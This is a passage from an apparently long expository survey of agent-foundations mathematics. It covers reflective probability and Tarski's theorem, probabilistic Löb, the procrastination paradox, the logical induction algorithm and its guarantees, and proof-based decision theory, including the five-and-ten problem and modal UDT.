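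*Infinitesimally False*, a later proposal, uses infinitesimals for truth itself. It builds on Łukasiewicz logic, which gives sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The degree of "not φ" is one minus the degree of φ, so the liar gets ½. In 1994 Greg Restall found an infinite sequence of sentences that can't be given consistent degrees. If the first sentence is completely true, it is false. If it falls short of complete truth by some fraction, the shortfall accumulates along the sequence until a later sentence is completely false, and that makes the first one completely true. The paper suggests making the shortfall so small that no ordinary finite number of steps can add it up to complete falsity. It leaves open whether this escapes Tarski's theorem or only produces another hierarchy, in which each theory can define truth for the smaller ones.

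### Why such a system exists

Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to show that the principle can hold for the whole language, not just for a few test sentences. The argument assumes that T is consistent and that its axioms don't mention the new symbol.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent functions on the extended language that give T's axioms probability 1. A isn't empty, since T has a model. It is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member, and it is compact, a technical condition that the fixed-point theorem needs.
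2. For each P in A, list every sentence a < P('φ') < b for which P(φ) really does lie between a and b. Let f(P) be the set of functions in A that give every sentence on this list probability 1. The functions in f(P) describe P correctly, but they needn't describe themselves correctly.
3. f(P) isn't empty. Take a model of T and interpret the new symbol as the function P. Every sentence on the list is true in this model, so the function that gives 1 to the model's truths and 0 to its falsehoods belongs to f(P). f(P) is also convex.
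4. Suppose that functions P₁, P₂, … approach P, that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and that Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q. Then Q belongs to f(P). If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is Pₙ(φ) from some n onwards. These Qₙ all give a < P('φ') < b probability 1, so Q does too.
5. Under these conditions, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that some P belongs to f(P). This P describes itself correctly, as the reflection principle requires.

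Step 4 depends on the open intervals. If the list used closed ones, Pₙ(φ) could approach an endpoint from outside and reach it only in the limit. Q would then have to assign probability 1 to a sentence even though none of the Qₙ had to.

G illustrates how the theorem works. If P(G) is below 1, every function in f(P) gives G probability 1. If P(G) is 1, the functions in f(P) only have to treat P('G') as extremely close to 1, so they can give G any probability, including 1, which matches P(G). Under the two-way principle, they would have to give G a probability below 1 when P(G) is 1, so no value of P(G) would match.

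MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The paper concludes that the theorem is in some sense an artefact of demanding infinite precision. That seems right for any single sentence. But the system can't make the general claim about itself, which is the kind an agent would want to make about a successor.

### What the system can't believe about itself

Let I be the sentence "P is coherent, gives T's axioms probability 1, and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence". I is true for the P in the theorem. But suppose I and G are both true inside some model. Since G is true, P('G') < 1. By the reflection principle in I, the sentence "P('G') < 1" then has probability 1. T proves that this sentence is equivalent to G, so by coherence G also has probability 1, which contradicts G. So I and G can't both be true, and since the system gives G probability 1, it must give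 I probability 0.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves an impossibility result of this kind. The inner principle is the reflection principle stated in the system's own language, as in I. A system that obeys the reflection principle can be certain of its own coherence, but it must give probability 0 to coherence and the inner principle both holding. This was disappointing because the work behind the result aimed for a system that gave its own reflection principle some positive probability, however small. Such a system could have conditioned on the principle and gained the ability to reason about itself in general, but conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. Researchers discussing the result considered giving the inner principle a fixed margin of error, but they didn't settle whether that would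 work.

Philosophical logicians have faced a similar choice. The knower paradox showed that a predicate can't have both Factivity (whatever it applies to is true) and Necessitation (it applies to every theorem). *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), which studies probabilities that apply to sentences about themselves, compares two standard theories of truth, FS, which gives up Factivity, and KF, which gives up Necessitation. The 2013 system weakens Necessitation slightly. When it assigns probability 1 to φ, it also assigns probability 1 to P('φ') > q for each fraction q below 1, but not necessarily to P('φ') = 1.

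### Löb's theorem for probabilities

The same small loss blocks Löb's theorem, as Stuart Armstrong argued in April 2013. Here □ₐφ means P('φ') ≥ 1 − a, or "φ has probability at least 1 − a". Under a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, if the system proved □ₐφ → φ for some a below 1, it would also prove φ.

Armstrong replaced the three derivability conditions with probabilistic ones. D1 hardly changes. In D2 the errors add up, so if φ → ψ has probability at least 1 − a and φ has probability at least 1 − b, then ψ has probability at least 1 − a − b. In D3, if φ has probability at least 1 − a, then for any b > 0, however small, the system is nearly certain that φ has probability at least 1 − a − b.

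Löb's proof used a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. The probabilistic proof uses one equivalent to a sentence such as "if ψ has probability at least 90%, then φ". The derivation runs as before up to step 6, but D3 uses up some of the margin, so the result is something like "if ψ has probability at least 91%, then φ". Step 7 needs the 90% version, because that is the one equivalent to ψ. The threshold in the result can be arbitrarily close to 90% but can't reach it, so the proof of ψ can't be completed.

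The proof of the probabilistic Löb theorem fails, and a counterexample shows that the theorem is false. Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction. A system that knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can prove that ⊥ has a probability below 90%, so it also proves "if ⊥ has probability at least 90%, then ⊥". If the probabilistic Löb theorem held, the system would then prove ⊥. PA, by contrast, can't prove the corresponding sentence □⊥ → ⊥ unless it is inconsistent.

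This removes one reason to think that an agent can't trust a successor, but it doesn't show how the agent could. The agent shouldn't want the general form of □ₐφ → φ, since some of what a reasonable successor believes with 90% probability will be false. A positive theorem would have to specify an agent, a successor and a rule for choosing actions, then prove that the agent approves the successor and is right to. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, said that the Löbian obstacle would not count as resolved without a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* offered only "a very crude extension" to probabilistic environments. In 2025, Demski and colleagues still described Armstrong's observation as suggesting a possibility, and wrote that tiling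 theorems were a long way from giving significant practical advice.

Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, the blogger qmaurmann (2014) set out to prove a probabilistic version because it would help to analyse the truth-teller, a sentence that asserts its own truth. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question for provability by showing that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable. Let H be the sentence "my probability is above ½". If P(H) is 1, the system is certain that P('H') is above ½, so it is certain of H. By the same reasoning, if P(H) is 0, it is certain that H is false. The fixed-point proof still works if A contains only functions with P(H) = 1, or only functions with P(H) = 0. The reflection principle therefore allows both values, and the system can believe H with no support beyond that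 belief.

### The procrastination paradox returns

An agent's belief that it will act later can support itself in much the same way. In the procrastination paradox, every version of an agent leaves a button for a later version to press. Fallenstein showed in *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014) that this paradox also affects Christiano's system.

Suppose the agent presses the button at time n exactly when it is less than certain that it will press it later. If Fₙ is the sentence "the agent presses the button at some time after n", this condition is P('Fₙ') < 1.

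1. Suppose that P(Fₙ) is below 1 for some n.
2. A press after time n + 1 is also a press after time n, so P(Fₙ₊₁) is at most P(Fₙ), and it is below 1 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P('Fₙ₊₁') < 1. This is the condition for pressing at time n + 1, so the system is certain that the agent presses then.
4. Hence the system is certain of Fₙ, which contradicts step 1.

So P(Fₙ) is 1 for every n. The agent is always certain that it will press the button later, and it never presses it. The agent can't be made stricter, because it already waits only when it is certain. If it instead waits whenever it is at least 99% sure, the same argument shows that it is always at least 99% sure and never presses the button.

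If the probability of a later press stays strictly above 99%, the system also assigns probability 1, for each particular n, to the agent not pressing at time n. But it assigns a probability above 99% to the agent pressing at some time. The models in which the agent presses at some time, but not at any particular n, contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the press happens at one of those. Marcello's waterfall has much the same defect.

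How much this matters is debatable. One explanation in the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* was that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that misses this fails to capture part of human reasoning. A later comment added that the paradox was still hard to take seriously, because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such problems seem unlikely to arise. That doubt seems weaker when the theory is meant to justify trust over an unlimited line of successors. Fallenstein suggested that it would help to consider only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. For example, if a press at time n is worth 0.9ⁿ, waiting always lowers the value of the press, so the agent presses immediately. But this restriction excludes an agent that doesn't care when the button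 gets pressed.

### Why no program can run it

The remaining problem is that no program can calculate a suitable P, although the fixed-point theorem shows that one exists. This problem doesn't come from self-reference. Suppose T is PA. A coherent P gives 1 to every sentence that PA proves and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. A program that computed P to within 0.4 would therefore separate provable sentences from refutable ones, by checking whether its answer was above or below ½. Logicians have proved that no program can do this and always finish.

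So even a rough approximation to P is out of reach, whether or not the language has a symbol for P. The difficulty is coherence, which requires the probabilities to reflect every logical consequence of T from the start. A program has to assign probabilities to sentences before it has derived those consequences, then revise the probabilities as it finds proofs.

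## Giving probabilities to statements not yet proved

A reasoner is logically omniscient if its probabilities reflect every logical consequence from the start. A program that is still searching for proofs can't be logically omniscient, so a theory of such programs needs a weaker standard that they can meet and that still rules out bad beliefs.

### Why probability theory assumes omniscience

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. Arithmetic then proves φ, so it also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". By the rules of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A reasoner that obeys these rules must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument makes the reasoner certain that it is false. In either case, the reasoner cannot give φ a probability of 10% before computing the digit.

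I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Bayes' theorem tells a reasoner how to revise its probabilities after a new observation, such as the result of a coin toss. But as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016), probability theory can't handle uncertainty that more thinking would remove, because an ideal Bayesian has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

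The usual argument for the rules of probability makes the same assumption. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. Bruno de Finetti argued that only a reasoner who obeys the rules can avoid every Dutch book. But as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can take advantage of a reasoner by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. If a reasoner gives φ a probability of 10%, a bookmaker who has computed the digit and found that it isn't a 7 can sell the reasoner a worthless bet for 10 cents.

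One could apply the rule about implication only after someone proves the implication, a relaxation of the kind Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. But this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. A program could give every sentence probability 0 and switch to 1 when it finds a proof. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but its probabilities would add no information beyond the proofs. Another program could assign probability 1 both to a computation outputting 0 and to the same computation outputting 1, until the computation finishes.

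### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea of a Dutch book but considered only bookmakers with limited computing power. Their theory describes a market with three parts.

The first is a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The second is a list of prices for each day. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is also the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.6, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 60 cents each. φ can be any sentence in the language. Levine suggests using the claim that another program will cooperate, so that an agent can have some confidence in it before anyone finds a proof.

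The third part is the traders, which are programs that produce a strategy for each day. A strategy takes the prices up to and including that day and outputs orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n is at most a fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

Orders must also vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in price can't make an order jump. This condition handles self-referential sentences like the liar. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy χ at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would balance the market. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market balances there.

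Garrabrant and colleagues decide whether a trader is beating the market by valuing its holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world makes each sentence either true or false and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem published by then true. Many plausible worlds contradict PA, but the theorems published so far don't rule them out.

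A trader's net worth in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each such share it has sold without owning. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

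A trader can make money on sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader spends $5 on ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader that could do this every day would exploit the market, so a logical inductor has to correct the prices.

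### How to set the prices

Meeting the criterion looks difficult because the prices depend on the orders and the orders depend on the prices. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* handles this in three steps:

1. List the traders. No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, but it can impose a time limit. The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it counts as placing no orders. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n the algorithm uses the first n entries.
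2. Cap the budgets. The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget in a plausible world. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, then adds up all the orders. The result is a single combined trader that can lose at most $2 in total.
3. Find prices at which the combined trader can't gain. Start with any trial prices. To the price of each sentence, add the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell. If the result is above 1 or below 0, replace it with 1 or 0. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices which this procedure leaves unchanged.

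At such prices, the combined trader buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells it only if it costs nothing, so neither trade can make a profit in any world. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. This keeps its total gain below $1.

For example, one trader has weight ½ and buys 0.9 − v shares of φ at price v, while another has weight ¼ and buys 0.3 − v shares. The price settles at 0.7, where their weighted orders cancel. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4, and each order comes to 0.1 shares after weighting.

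The algorithm meets the criterion because the combined trader would share in any listed trader's success. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, since some budget would be large enough to cover its losses. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. But those gains never reach $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

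### A trader that forces a price up

Suppose a short program writes down sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of them theorems, but the proof of φₙ appears only on day 2ⁿ. Suppose also that the market always prices φₙ at 60 cents on day n. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy the next share available:

| Day | Event | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
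| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Buys φ₂ | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | φ₂ proved; buys φ₄ | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| 16 | φ₄ proved; buys φ₁₆ | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 65,536 | φ₁₆ proved; buys the next share | $0.60 | $1.60 |

The trader never risks more than 60 cents, and each proof adds 40 cents to its net worth. Its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing these sentences at 60 cents.

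This trader isn't quite admissible, because its order jumps from one share to nothing when the price rises above 60 cents. An admissible version buys a full share at 60 cents or less, nothing at 70 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. It also has to check within its time limit whether a proof has appeared. It may notice a proof long after its publication, which delays the profit but doesn't reduce it.

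The algorithm's own bounds limit how much this trader can earn. The combined trader gains at most $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so a copy with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the trader is 20th on the list and has a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. The trader earns 40 cents on each purchase at 60 cents, so it can complete fewer than 16 million of them. A real trader would probably come much later on the list and have a far higher limit. The bounds limit the number of purchases but not the number of days, because the price can stay too low while the trader waits for a proof. In the table, the third wait lasts 65,520 days.

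### Prices that run ahead of proofs

The same trader could buy at any price up to 99 cents and still gain at least a cent each time, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach $1. This is the provability induction theorem: for any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 if the theory proves all of them and to 0 if it refutes all of them. Like the theorems below, it assumes that the theory is consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out every world that contradicts the theory.

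The program has to write the sentences down quickly, but checking them can take much longer. Suppose another program, a very slow one, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA can't prove this for all inputs at once but can prove it for each particular n by running the program. A logical inductor learns to give the nth instance a probability close to 1 by day n, however long the run would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could have learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

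The prices also come to reflect logical relations between unsettled sentences. If the theory proves for each n that exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true, the three prices on day n approach a total of $1. If the total stayed at 90 cents, a trader could buy all three and collect $1 without knowing which output was right. The theorem covers any fixed number of sentence sequences related in this way, provided that an efficient program can write them down.

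The limit to polynomial time matters less than it seems. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the sequence of a logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. These days are so far apart that a strategy whose running time is exponential in the position in this sequence is polynomial in the original day number.

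### What the prices become in the limit

The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. The trader could do this without predicting the swings, and would gain at least 20 cents per cycle while risking no more than 40 cents.

The limiting prices, written P∞, are coherent in the sense that Christiano and colleagues used in 2013, so every theorem has probability 1. No program can calculate coherent probabilities, but a program can produce a sequence of prices that approaches them. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already did this. Logical induction improves on it by also guaranteeing properties of the prices along the way.

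If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but the number of shares would grow without limit, and each could still turn out to be worth $1.

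Because these prices stay above 0, we can add a new axiom ψ by conditioning on it. The new price of φ is Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ)/Pₙ(ψ), capped at 1, and the new prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

The limiting prices, P∞, can also be used to learn from observation. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, describes an ideal but uncomputable predictor that assigns weight to every program that could be producing a sequence of data, with more weight on simpler programs. If the language has symbols for an infinite sequence of bits, and the theory has no axioms about those bits, then P∞ gives every finite string of them at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. In this sense, one system can handle uncertainty about both logic and the world.

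### Calibration and the digits of π

The truth values of many sentences follow no pattern that an efficient program can detect. For example, the sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7" use the Ackermann function, Ack, which grows so fast that nobody can compute these digits beyond the first few values of n. Each sentence is true or false, and the probability assigned to it will eventually go to 1 or 0, but until then 10% seems right.

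The theorem's definition of "no detectable pattern" uses weightings. A weighting gives each sentence a weight from 0 to 1, which may depend continuously on the market's prices. An efficient program must be able to generate the weights, and they must add up to infinity. A sequence has no detectable pattern, or is pseudorandom with frequency p, if the weighted fraction of true sentences tends to p for every such weighting. If an efficient program can write down the sequence, the theory proves or disproves every sentence in it, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

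If the price stayed at 5 cents when the frequency was 10%, a trader could buy shares that paid 10 cents on average. For π, the theorem gives 10% only if the digits are this hard to predict, which Garrabrant and colleagues assume.

A related theorem covers calibration. Suppose a logical inductor gives prices near 80% to infinitely many sentences in such a sequence. If the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80%. But it may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether a hard-to-compute digit of π is even. For someone who can't predict the digits, 50% is the right probability for every sentence. But a cluster of a billion true sentences is nine times as large as all the earlier clusters together,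 so after it at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. A later cluster of false sentences reverses this. When the fraction doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it comes close to the stated probability infinitely often, and the predictions can look badly wrong most of the time in between.

### Confidence in the system's own consistency

Suppose PA is consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. A logical inductor for PA learns by day n to assign a probability close to 1 to the statement that no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols.

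A logical inductor for PA can come to believe that no proof of length n or less in PA reaches a contradiction, without conflicting with Gödel's second theorem. For each n, PA can prove this statement by checking every possible proof up to that length, so the result is a case of provability induction. The inductor also comes to believe the same thing about stronger consistent theories, such as ZFC if it is consistent. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor learns to distrust the nth one by day n, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is far too long to find. A program that trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction in it would get the consistent theories right but would keep trusting these inconsistent ones.

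Assuming PA is sound, however, it can neither prove nor refute the general sentence "PA is consistent", so a logical inductor's probability for that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Some worlds compatible with PA contain a "proof" of a contradiction whose code number is larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and proving more theorems in PA never rules these worlds out. A logical inductor can therefore assign a probability near 1 to the failure of any particular search for a contradiction, while its probability that all such searches fail does not approach 1.

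In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should become certain of a true general statement as it sees more and more instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet this requirement, are non-dogmatic and are coherent even in a weak sense. Logical induction does not meet Gaifman's requirement. This is a substantial loss for an agent that has to trust its own reasoning, but any computable method would have to lack at least one of the three properties.

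### Beliefs about current prices

The prices come from a program, so the language can express statements about them, and the logical inductor puts prices on those statements too. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ that an efficient program can write down, and bounds aₙ and bₙ that an efficient program can generate from the prices. There is a margin δₙ and an error εₙ, both shrinking to 0, such that:

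- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" has a price above 1 − εₙ on day n;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then the same sentence has a price below εₙ.

So a logical inductor's estimates of its own current probabilities become accurate. The 2013 reflection principle gave complete certainty that a probability lay within an open interval whenever it did, but no program could compute probabilities that satisfied the principle. A program can compute a logical inductor's probabilities, but the guarantee holds only approximately and only on sufficiently late days. Other theorems cover a logical inductor's estimates of its own later probabilities.

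The margin δₙ allows for sentences like the liar sentence. The 2013 system gave the sentence "my probability is below 0.3" a probability of exactly 0.3, and a logical inductor approaches the same kind of answer. If χₙ is equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents", traders buy χₙ when its price is clearly below 80 cents and sell it when its price is clearly above, so the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The same holds for any threshold strictly between $0 and $1.

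Each χₙ is still true or false, depending on whether its price is just under 80 cents. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can systematically profit by guessing whether χₙ is true.

### What the guarantees cost

None of these theorems gives a day by which the prices will be good. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with any other computable prices, the result is still a logical inductor, because changes on a finite number of days can change a trader's total gains by only a finite amount. The criterion therefore places no constraint on the beliefs of any particular day.

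Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no logical inductor for a theory like PA has a computable deadline by which its prices for theorems must be close to 1. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε and compute a day after which the price of φ must stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Another program could then decide whether PA proves φ by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. Since no program can decide what PA proves, no program can compute these deadlines.

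This rules out a general deadline for all theorems. Useful bounds may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, and the paper lists the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

The algorithm is also impractically slow. To keep a trader within its budget, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences that the trader has traded, which for 100 sentences means up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. It then searches for prices by brute force. Users also can't direct its effort towards a question that matters for a decision, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Garrabrant and colleagues never meant it for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff's predictor, which can't be run but shares its basic idea with many practical methods that combine the predictions of several models. They suggested trying a small set of fast traders in a narrow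 domain, with approximate prices, but didn't test the idea.

Even with unlimited computing power, it would be hard to learn from a logical inductor why a sentence is probable. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues acknowledge that how it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A logical inductor gives more influence to strategies that have done well so far, whatever the reason for their success. That is enough for the guarantees above, but it doesn't provide the kind of explanation a mathematician can usually give for thinking a conjecture is probably true. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction with a method that would estimate a quantity from explicit but incomplete arguments about it.

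Many different price sequences satisfy the logical induction criterion but, surprisingly, the average of two of them may not. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows this, answering a question from Sam Eisenstat.

The limiting prices fail too. A researcher who writes as Diffractor showed that a market using P∞ every day could be exploited, even though P∞ is coherent and gives every theorem probability 1. Suppose there are n yes-or-no statements about which the theory has no axioms. The limiting prices of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers add up to $1, so at least one combination costs no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Because the prices never change, a trader can check one combination per day until it finds a cheap one. It buys 2 shares at 25 cents or less, then 4 shares of another combination at 6.25 cents or less, then 8 at about 1.6 cents or less, and so on. It spends at most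 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, so its total spending never exceeds $1. But each combination could be the true one, so the highest plausible value of its holdings grows without limit.

This strategy fails against a true logical inductor, because the inductor's later prices respond to what traders do. The exploitability of constant prices seems more puzzling than damaging, since the trader may never receive any of the money. The definition of exploitation counts merely possible gains, even if they stay unresolved forever. Unpublished work, most of it by Eisenstat, reportedly weakens the criterion so that constant prices can meet it. However, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, so the change would admit no new general-purpose algorithms.

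## Choosing an action when one's own choice is a fact of logic

A logical inductor can assign a probability to any sentence, but an agent also has to act, which means comparing the option it will take with the ones it won't. If the agent is a fixed program in a deterministic world, the sentence "I take this option" is false for every option but one, and often provably false.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains why the two standard theories struggle when an agent's own choice is a fact of logic. Evidential decision theory computes the expected payoff conditional on the agent taking an action, which means dividing by zero if the agent is certain it won't take that action. A little uncertainty doesn't always solve the problem. If the agent would take its best action only after a cosmic ray disrupted its hardware, then conditional on taking that action,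 its hardware is faulty, so the action looks bad.

Causal decision theory changes the action in a model of the world and holds fixed everything the action doesn't cause. So it defects against an exact copy of itself, even though the two programs logically can't give different outputs.

Both theories lack an account of logical counterfactuals, meaning what would follow if a program output something that it doesn't in fact output.

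### The five-and-ten problem

Vladimir Slepnev suggested using proofs for this. In the model that Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes, the agent searches in a system such as PA for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u", then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. The agent needs no separate method for finding copies of itself in the world, because a proof can show that another program always gives the same output as the agent.

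*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this goes wrong when an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and keeps whichever it takes. The agent searches at length for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that no such proof should exist.

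Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □P → P.
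5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistake, and P is true, but only because the agent acts on it. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the agent goes wrong precisely when its search is long enough. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Fallenstein with noticing the problem first, describes an agent that checks proofs from a malicious proof searcher, which can make the agent choose badly by giving it a valid proof.

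The tiling agents of 2013 didn't have this problem. As Fallenstein explained in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, they need only a proof that the action they take achieves the goal, so they never consider what the alternatives would lead to. The problem arises when an agent compares actions, and also when an agent has a fallback option that it abandons only for something provably better. If the fallback is to take the 10, a spurious proof that the 10 pays 1 is enough to make the agent take the 5.

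### Ruling out spurious proofs

The standard fix is the chicken rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. PA could then verify that the agent took the action, which would contradict the proof, so if PA is consistent, no such proof exists. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that taking the 10 pays 10. If PA also proved that taking the 10 pays 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, so the chicken rule excludes this spurious proof as long as PA is consistent.

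Another fix is to change the order of the search. The algorithm in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the one it is considering. The agent now acts only on a proof that the action it takes has a good outcome. Taking the action makes the proof's "if" clause true, so the agent gets that outcome if PA is sound. In the five-and-ten problem, the algorithm finds a proof that taking the 10 pays 10 and stops searching.

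This protects the agent only when it reasons about itself. Suppose we ask the algorithm what a different program should do. That program always outputs "Low", but could in principle have output "Medium" or "High". PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that "Medium" would lead to the best outcome. The algorithm may therefore recommend "Medium" even if "High" is better. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a reason to doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand counterfactuals.

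### How good the proof-based rule can be

Modal UDT is the best-to-worst algorithm written in provability logic, with an unlimited search for proofs. In 2014 Fallenstein proved that it performs optimally on a large class of problems. These problems have finitely many actions and outcomes, and their rules can refer to what PA proves. They must also be provably extensional, which means the logic GL proves that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how its code arrives at it. For every such problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get when it searches for proofs in PA plus φ.

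To prove this, let φ state which outcome each action leads to. PA plus φ then proves that a best action leads to the best available outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to a better one. If it did, the agent would take that action and, since PA plus φ is sound, would get an outcome that no agent can get.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory in this framework if its proof system can prove what the other theory does on the problem and which outcome it gets. φ doesn't have to be tailored so closely to the problem that it amounts to an answer key, since a strong enough statement about PA's consistency will do.

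The theorem doesn't give one agent that does best on every problem, because for any φ there is a provably extensional problem that rewards every action except the one modal UDT chooses with that φ. A different φ would solve that problem but fail on another.

The theorem can also fail when a problem isn't extensional. Suppose action 2 always gets a middling outcome. Action 1 gets the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case action 1 gets the worst. An agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA doesn't prove false things about the agent. But modal UDT takes action 2, because to take action 1 it would need a proof that action 1 has the best outcome, and from that PA could derive its own consistency.

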